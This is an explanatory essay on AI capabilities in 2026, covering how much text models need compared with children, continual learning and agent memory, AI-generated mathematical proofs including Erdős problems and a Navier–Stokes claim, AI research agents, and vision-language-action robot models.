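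The experiment used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When the researchers had GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3 reason step by step before each choice, all three did better than people during the free turns, and GPT-5 and Qwen3 lost less in the test. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 play the on-screen version that people had used, and reached the same overall conclusions. These models are all older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so it would be worth giving Astra the same 144 turns to see which potions it tries.

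## How much experience learning takes, and whether it lasts

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to work out an unfamiliar game, but that count leaves out its training. If training counts as experience, a language model needs far more of it than a person does. People also keep much of what they learn, while a model with fixed weights keeps only what the software around it saves.

### A child's words and a model's text

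Researchers estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from samples, because nobody has a full record. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by the age of five. He put the upper limit for a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week at about 400 million. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years, which is within Frank's range for young children.

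Olmo 3 is a good model for the comparison because Ai2 has released its training data. Its pre-training used 5.93 trillion tokens and its last stages 45 billion. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, there were another 150 billion in between. As a rule of thumb, four tokens make about three English words, so the calculation is:

5.93 + 0.15 + 0.045 = 6.125 trillion tokens

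6.125 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 4.6 trillion words

4.6 trillion ÷ 60 million ≈ 77,000

| Person | Words heard or read | Olmo 3's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 770,000 |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk at home | 60 million | 77,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 11,500 |

A child who heard a million words a month would need about 380,000 years to hear as many words as Olmo 3 trained on. Other models train on even more. Ai2 reports that Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size and ability, trained on six times as many tokens as Olmo 3.

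*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the gap between models and people at a factor of 100,000 to a million. That roughly fits the figures for young children, but the gap is much smaller for an adult who reads a lot.

### What the ratio leaves out

Children see, touch and move things while people talk about them, and adults adjust their replies to what a child has just said or done. Frank lists both as possible reasons why people need so little language. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* adds that word counts usually omit the language that children produce themselves. The counts therefore miss part of a child's experience, but it is hard to say how much the missing part explains. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight alone can't explain why people need so little language.

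Frank's other candidate is evolution, which may have given infants some basic knowledge of objects and other people, or a brain arranged to learn such things quickly. But the human genome is too small to hold anything like the amount of text a language model is trained on. Its roughly 3 billion letters would fit in about 750 megabytes, while Olmo 3's pre-training text takes up 23.7 terabytes. A better way of learning would fit in a genome much more easily than the facts themselves, and Sutskever thinks people have something like that.

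The ratio also makes models look less efficient than they are, because it ignores how much more they learn. No five-year-old can discuss contract law or write Python, and no adult knows as many facts as a frontier model does. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn one ability, such as English grammar.

### Children speed up

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) examines whether children learn more from each hearing of a word as they grow. In its model, each time a child hears a word, they get closer to knowing it. The study used parents' reports of which words their children said, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months in three languages.

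In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age as follows:

odds ∝ age<sup>κ</sup>

If κ (kappa) is 1, children learn the same amount from each hearing of a word at any age, and a child who is 10 per cent older has 10 per cent better odds of knowing the word. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, which means that being 10 per cent older multiplies the odds by about 2.7 to 3.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

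Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, and estimated the same exponent from how quickly the models learned to predict each word. It was about 1, which means that the models learned more words as they were trained on more text, but didn't get better at learning them.

Some of the children's acceleration must come from growing up, since their memory and speech improve. Parents' reports also can't separate knowing a word from being able to say it. And GPT-2 is a very old design. A frontier model can use an invented word correctly after one definition in its input, which looks a lot like what the preschooler did with "ibex". Frank acknowledges that language models develop this in-context learning, though typically only after far more data than a child gets. Children seem to learn how to learn *early*, and this difference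 may matter more than the total number of words.

### Training on a child's share of text

BabyLM, an annual competition that started in 2023, comes closest to the fairer comparison. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Since 2025, the rules have limited training to ten passes over the text.

One of its main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects that move between boxes, and understanding short passages.

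Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these winners on the language tasks:

| Division | Winner | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Learning from a teacher model | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |

Simple Diffusion learned by filling in hidden words. AMLM chose which words to hide based on how hard they were for it to predict. BLM wrote endings to stories and learned from the scores a larger model gave them. The baselines in the top two rows are versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, that the organisers retrained under the new limit. No entry beat GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word division, so progress there seems to have stalled for a year.

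Some of the models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. This suggests that the ratio of 77,000 greatly overstates how much text a model needs to learn grammar.

The models did much worse at using language. None of them understood passages as well as people or Llama did. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a paper that found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker is unhelpful or off the point. They also wanted to replace some tests that require extra training with plain prompts, but gave up because robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little text. They cite earlier work suggesting that a mechanism needed for in-context learning develops only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn a new board game at school, though even people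 who read a lot have met only a fraction of that much language by the age of 20.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 competition would add a division for English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show the 10-million-word leaderboard, which is separate from the judging for awards, as it stood on 8 September. Their own entry led with an overall score of 42.25, and they credit the research behind it to an AI system called Qiushi Engine. The overall score is an average that includes measures of how closely models resemble human readers and learners, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table. The ten entries they list scored 67 to 73 per cent on BLiMP, but only 36 to 41 per cent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5 per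 cent.

This comparison still favours the models in some ways. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, point out that a child hears each conversation once, while a model that goes over 100 million words ten times gets a billion words of exposure. The training text also often differs from what children hear. Two thirds of the 2024 winner's text came from educational web pages and machine-written material, and the 2025 winner in the smaller division used no speech addressed to children.

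More realistic text may not help, though. Bazin and colleagues found that it had mixed effects on the scores. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on recordings of individual children's surroundings. With more text, these models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text did.

### More computation for the same text

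A developer who has run out of new text can still use more computation, most obviously by training a larger model on the same text repeatedly. But eventually the model begins to memorise quirks of the text and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

An ensemble avoids some of this. The developer trains several models on the same text and averages the probabilities they give to the next word. Training measures error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the correct word. Suppose one model gives it 0.9 and another gives it 0.1:

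average of their errors = (0.105 + 2.303) ÷ 2 = 1.20

error of their average = −ln 0.5 = 0.69

Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction's error is never higher than the models' average error, and it is lower whenever the models disagree.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines ensembles with larger models and stronger safeguards against memorising. It also investigates training one smaller model to imitate the ensemble, which would take less computation to run. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) found that using more computation on fixed data could make predictions worse under existing training recipes, but always improved them with better training settings and ensembles. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explores models that run their input through the same layers repeatedly.

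In the two text-only divisions of the 2025 BabyLM competition, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between how much computation a team used and its score.

These methods may be less artificial than they look, since people also think back over what they have heard. The BabyLM organisers once used this argument to defend unlimited passes over the text. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers never justified it, and that it makes large assumptions about how children learn grammar. To learn from only as many words as a child hears in a talkative home, a model would have to get as much from one word as models now get from tens of thousands. That is still a long way off for most of what a frontier model knows.

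### Why new learning can erase old skills

Models need a lot of text to learn, and this matters more because they have to keep learning. The world changes and, as Sutton argues, it is too big for anyone to teach in advance.

Changing the weights after each new lesson risks catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show why. Let its answer be

answer = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *a* + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *b*

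and suppose it has learned to answer 2 when *a* and *b* are both 1, using *w*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Only *w*<sub>1</sub> affects this new answer, so training raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 3 and leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> alone. The new answer is right, but the old question now gets 3 + 1 = 4.

The model can fit both answers, since the weights 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training on the new question alone doesn't lead to those weights. Mixing the old question back into the training would move the weights to those values. Another common remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered before. In this example, a penalty on each weight separately would stop *w*<sub>1</sub> somewhere between 1 and 3, and both answers would be partly wrong.

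Mixing old and new material works well for large, planned updates. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes adding pictures and sound to the smaller version of an open model by training it on roughly 4 trillion more tokens, including text. Mixing is much less practical when the lesson is a single remark from one client.

A developer who tests an updated model only on old questions could also miss damage to its skills. In controlled tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a model could recover its score on familiar examples and still be unable to apply the same skill to new ones.

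### Notes, long inputs and retrieval

Most products avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone and storing experience somewhere else.

| Method | What survives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | The full record, up to a limit | It gets expensive, and the model may overlook details |
| Notes | What the model chose to write down | The model leaves out something that matters later |
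| Retrieval from a searchable store | The full record | The search misses the right item, or the model doesn't know to look |
| Updates to the weights | Patterns that take up no input | Old skills suffer, and the model may not be able to use new facts flexibly |

The long input is the simplest option, and it also lets a model use facts more flexibly. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could use a fact in both directions when the fact was in its input, but usually not when it had learned the fact through ordinary fine-tuning.

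It is limited by the length of the input and the computation required. An employee who works 1,000 hours in six months and takes in 5,000 words an hour would take in 5 million words, or nearly 7 million tokens. Muse Ember, a small model that Meta announced in November 2026, accepts 1 million tokens at a time, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). In a standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

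Prices are falling, though. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* that Anthropic cut the price of rereading material a model has already processed by 75 per cent, to 25 cents per million tokens. An agent that reread a million tokens at each of 400 steps a day would still cost 100 dollars a day for the rereading alone. That would be cheap for an agent doing the work of a good lawyer's assistant but expensive for one sorting invoices.

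### Learning from supplied documents

These substitutes work only if models can learn from the material they are given. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with material such as product manuals, experimental data and research papers. A model has to apply knowledge that its training is unlikely to have covered, for example by following an unfamiliar system of rules, carrying out a procedure or finding a pattern in data.

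Experts wrote the 1,899 tasks, with about 17 marking criteria for each. The documents average about 10,400 tokens, so they easily fit into a modern model's input. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods for helping models with such tasks and found limited gains over putting everything in the prompt. It also listed the tasks' requirements and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the supplied material, mostly to explicit statements, so more storage wouldn't help a model that overlooks them.

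*CLBench-V* (2026) extends the idea to charts, maps and pictures. It separates finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge well enough to transfer it, and treats the last as the hardest. Experts wrote the *CL-bench* tasks, which suggests that people can do them, but that isn't a measured human baseline. A fair baseline would give people the same documents and a time limit, since few people can absorb the longest manual in the set, at 65,000 tokens, in one sitting.

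Tests like these also can't show lasting improvement, because the documents stay in the input throughout and the system never has to work without them.

### Patel's employee and the long input

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". In the earlier example, a new researcher takes about six months to become net productive.

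In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replied that the limits Patel described exist only for people who don't use the tools fully, and that 100 hours of experimenting wasn't enough to find out what the tools can do. Using them better surely helps, as the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 showed. But a person who has to spend hundreds of hours arranging an agent's notes and instructions is doing some of the learning.

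A better reply is that a long enough input makes continual learning unnecessary. The agent could keep every message, correction and result from its six months and learn from them in context. This is more plausible than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's models improved so much at ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved more of their earlier reasoning. But each game has a fixed goal and lasts hundreds of moves, not months. An agent with six months of records has to notice, for example, that a complaint from March explains a request in August, and it could still miss the connection with both in its input.

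Some of the employee's improvement also comes from gradually getting passwords, introductions and trust, rather than from learning. An agent without them would look like a slow learner.

A measured learning curve could settle most of this. An employer would give new staff and agents the same job for 26 weeks, with the same access, and mark a fresh batch of equally hard tasks each week. Some of the agents would keep their memory, in whatever form the developer liked, while identical agents would start every week with none. These results are invented:

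| | Week 1 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| New employees | 50% | 85% |
| Agents that keep their memory | 80% | 84% |
| Agents that start afresh each week | 80% | 80% |

Here the agents improve by 4 points and the people by 35, so Patel would be right about learning. An employer might still prefer the agents, which were better for most of the six months and nearly as good at the end. If the agents with memory instead went from 50 to 85 per cent, as the people did, and those without stayed at 50, stored experience would be substituting for human memory. The long-input reply would hold only if the curve kept rising after the record had grown too long for an agent to reread. The last batch should also include some tasks from week one, to test what each group had forgotten.

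### Agents that stay on

By late 2026 the large companies were selling agents meant for this sort of continuous work. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes three. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and OpenAI says Dots keep their context across ongoing projects. Meta's Muse remembers details about its user from earlier conversations, and Google's Gemini Spark keeps working when the user's device is off. ETV Bharat reports that in November OpenAI let a single Dot use several of its owner's computers.

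Shivam describes saved context and memories, not weights that change with each user's experience. That would still answer Patel if the agents got steadily better at their jobs, but remembering a user's preferences is very different from becoming a better accountant. Parekh mentions customers' accounts of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 working unattended for 38 hours, but these are evidence of long operation more than of learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can have six months of experience with a Dot before the end of March 2027.

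## Results that were new to human knowledge

If a model proves something nobody had proved before, the finished proof can't have been in its training data. In 2026, AI systems produced many such results in mathematics. These results are better evidence of ability beyond the training data than exam scores are, but how much better depends on what was new about them.

Most research combines known methods in a new way. Occasionally someone invents a new method, which others then use on problems its inventor never considered. Research also needs new questions. A new combination can consist entirely of methods from the training data, although finding the right one may be extremely hard. A new method or question would be stronger evidence, but both are harder to recognise. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent."

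### Problems with answers and problems without

The people who wrote FrontierMath's problems already knew the answers, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier in September 2026 did not represent a set of discoveries. The same month, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, released a test made up of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test's 68 conjectures, which were still open in August and were nearly all posed by the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

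Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and no human help. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades without success, so a score of 3 per cent is a better result here than it would be in an exam. The whole run cost about 20,000 dollars, or 10,000 for each problem solved. The score may understate what the models can do, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean.

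Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it solved five of the problems:

| Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set whose subsets all have different sums must contain a large number | Disproof | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| An infinite graph can be almost two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproof | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
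| Sums of pairs from a set of numbers have many different prime factors | Proof | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| A graph with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| Every rational growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs for some forbidden graph | Proof | 1 of 3 | 617 |

These attempts cost over 220,000 dollars in total. They included 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, all of which failed.

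Erdős made the conjecture in the top row in 1931. It concerns sets like {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose 16 subsets, counting the empty one, all have different sums. The largest member of this set is 7, or about 0.44 × 2<sup>4</sup>. He thought that for a set of *n* numbers with this property, the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can go as low as anyone likes if *n* is large enough.

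Its proof of the tree conjecture, which Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962, is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

Astra's argument goes through every possible ordering of the points and counts how many of them have a line to the point that comes first. If the graph has *m* lines, the total over all orderings is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each line counts once in every ordering that starts at either of its ends. If the graph lacks some tree with *k* points, a step-by-step argument shows that the same total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Therefore

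2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

So a graph with more lines than this must contain the tree.

This looks like a new use of a very old technique, counting one thing in two ways. The new part seems to be the choice of what to count. Mathematicians had missed it for 64 years, so calling it "only a combination" seems to understate its value. Astra also found three apparently distinct proofs of the result about prime factors, each giving a different bound, which would be odd if it were reproducing one partly memorised source.

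Adamczewski and Bloom don't claim to know how original the solutions are. They write that a small change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem, and that experts have not yet properly digested these proofs.

The 3 per cent figure is also no longer a good guide to the best systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the project's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

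### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI had already used the same unreleased model on the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem. The prize question is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and becomes thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force drives the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows this, but the proof doesn't settle whether the same could happen without such a force.

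The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the Navier–Stokes effort produced roughly 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

Although the agents did the mathematics, OpenAI's staff directed the search. They started it on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and moved more agents onto the problem. They also used another AI tool to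 collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

Astra translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours, and it passed the check. But the paper is 166 pages long, and in September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think any person had completely verified it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included two of the most striking results. One of these was about the Riemann zeta function, and a person edited its write-up.

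The 9 per cent obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 isn't a reliable success rate. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and some are partial solutions. It also hasn't released the list of problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it should, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

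The claimed zeta result is a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2, and the manuscript claims to prove that there are none with real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that the result would earn a person "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. International Business Times noted at the time that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result.

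Checking has been slow. At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems came with a Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, OpenAI's repository listed one for about 42 per cent of the main results. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof.

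OpenAI found some errors itself and withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a wrong sign in an argument. The error also invalidated a construction that two of the papers used. OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof.

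Other manuscripts are hard to judge because experts can't follow them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work.

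A badly written proof can still be correct, but it is much harder to tell whether it contains a new method. Mathematicians must understand a method before they can use it on other problems. In September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

At least one AI proof quickly helped other researchers. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, researchers had used related techniques to solve other important problems. The proof used an existing branch of mathematics in a new way, so the line between a new combination of known ideas and a new method isn't sharp.

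### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. In Epoch's test, a separate program also confirmed that the model had proved exactly the stated conjecture, without extra assumptions. These checks virtually rule out logical errors. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

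The check also reveals nothing about where the idea came from. If a student copies a friend's correct proof, Lean will accept both copies.

A solution credited to an AI system may already have been published. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed. Bloom had marked the problems "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. Lean would have accepted the proofs in those papers, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

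Astra's work in August 2026 raised a subtler version of the same problem. One of its ten announced results concerned the soficity problem in group theory. People had already made crucial progress on it in two recent papers, but OpenAI seemed to ignore these in its press release, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers show people had not been stuck on the problem, though he accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their own paper. Building on recent work is normal in mathematics, but it makes Astra's contribution smaller than the press release suggested.

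The Navier–Stokes dispute is more serious. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster also claimed that OpenAI sent the decisive prompt only after hearing about their method.

OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it can't rule out, but thinks it unlikely, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were the first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, which its own result doesn't include. This difference makes simple copying less likely but doesn't rule out a borrowed idea. An independent inspection of the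 prompts and training data could help settle the matter.

Even by OpenAI's account, the agents had some outside help. The rumour was useful information because it made a famous problem look solvable, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the problem within days. This isn't cheating, since mathematicians also try harder when they hear that a rival has succeeded.

The same difficulty could arise in other sciences. Suppose biologists share their unpublished findings about an enzyme with a model, which then helps to identify a new enzyme system. Dated records of the conversations would be the best evidence of what the model added to those findings. Laboratory tests can confirm that an enzyme works, but like Lean, they can't show who had the idea.

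Epoch's Erdős test gives the clearest evidence of new results among these cases. The agents had no internet access, their library of papers stopped at 2022, and Bloom had chosen problems that specialists knew well. A complete solution could already exist in the literature, but that is very unlikely. Astra's two official solutions seem to be at least new combinations of existing ideas.

### Research without a checkable answer

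An AI agent working on a mathematical proof can use Lean to check whether the proof is complete, but most research has no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new tabular data differ from a model's training data.

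Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. This went better than predicted. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers.

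The agents failed mainly in judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned to explore for about 40 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of these faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

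Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The original researchers had also worked on their questions for months, and a paper that a good doctoral student wrote in six days might well be rejected too. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but nobody has published the same test with Astra, which did far better than either model on unfamiliar games. The result shows what agents lacked in mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

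### Altman's comparison with the best scientists

Altman's statement that AI is "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists is easiest to defend for problems that someone has already stated precisely. No mathematician has ever solved hundreds of open problems in a few weeks, and this comparison would still favour AI if half of OpenAI's manuscripts turned out to be wrong.

The failures don't change this much. Astra failed to solve 66 of the 68 Erdős problems in the official run, but so had everyone else who had tried them. Nobody knows how many a leading mathematician would solve with 72 hours for each, but it would probably be close to none. Failures matter more when a company doesn't report them. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems in September and announced a solution to one. A company that can afford thousands of attempts can publish an impressive list of successes, whereas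 a scientist has time for far fewer and has to choose problems carefully.

People chose most of these problems. Bloom selected the Erdős problems, OpenAI's staff decided to work on Navier–Stokes, and the Kirgis researchers wrote the questions for the agents. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics.

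However, several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model itself had posed some of the problems in the 722 manuscripts, Infobae reports. Those problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can produce new questions as well as answers. But it could also keep only the questions it can answer, and Buzzard's count of seven relevant papers out of 30 suggests that many of the results may not interest specialists. The best scientists are known for questions that other people spend years working on, and it is too early to tell whether any of these questions will be like that.

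## Acting in the physical world

Language models proved new theorems in 2026, but none of the nine leading models tested in November could reliably load a dishwasher. Roboticists had noticed this contrast by the 1980s, when Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This pattern is commonly called Moravec's paradox, including in *Simulation and Human Mocap*, a primer on training robots.

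Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, and people do these things so well that they hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it. A second explanation for language models is their training data, which includes plenty of written mathematics but very little about physical skills such as how tightly to hold an egg.

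### From a picture to a movement

Many of the best recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains. They took a language model that could also read images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given the instruction "put the plate on the stove", a typical VLA works roughly like this:

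1. A camera photographs the scene, and software turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. The instruction becomes tokens, as in any language model. Many VLAs also receive the arm's current position.
2. The network processes all of this together and outputs seven numbers. Three say how far the gripper should move in each direction, three say how it should rotate, and one says how far it should open or close.
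3. Ordinary control software works out which joint angles would produce that movement and drives the motors.
4. The camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

A language model outputs tokens rather than measurements, so developers can divide the range of each movement into small steps and give each step its own token. If a robot's gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way and that range has 256 steps, each step is about 0.4 millimetres.

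Speed is a problem for large models. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights and produced only one to three commands a second. π0, a later VLA from the start-up Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion weights and takes 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement. A model that small contains much less knowledge about the world, so some companies use a language model to choose what to do and a VLA to carry it out.

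VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the pictures and commands. Training then makes the recorded commands more probable, much as pre-training does with the next token. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* describes a cheap two-armed kit in which one arm copies the movements a person makes with the other. Developers also use headsets that track a person's fingers. They can vary a recorded demonstration in a simulator and discard the versions that fail, which avoids the limit of 24 hours of data per robot per day. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, its model for household tasks, on both robot data and material from the web, according to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026).

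When a robot arm learns by imitation, a small slip can leave it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, which makes its next command more likely to be wrong too. The task can also change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils and now has to pick up blue ones, and describes new combinations of scenes, objects and actions as the hardest case.

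### Reasoning about space

A robot's planner has to judge where things are and what will happen to them, even if another system moves the arm. People were far better than models at some questions of this kind in DynaPix, a small picture test.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested how well models could steer a simulated four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks. A separate program handled the walking, so the models only had to decide where to go. In one task, coloured markers led the robot along a winding path and then vanished, and the model had to steer the robot back from memory. In another, invisible walls blocked the direct route.

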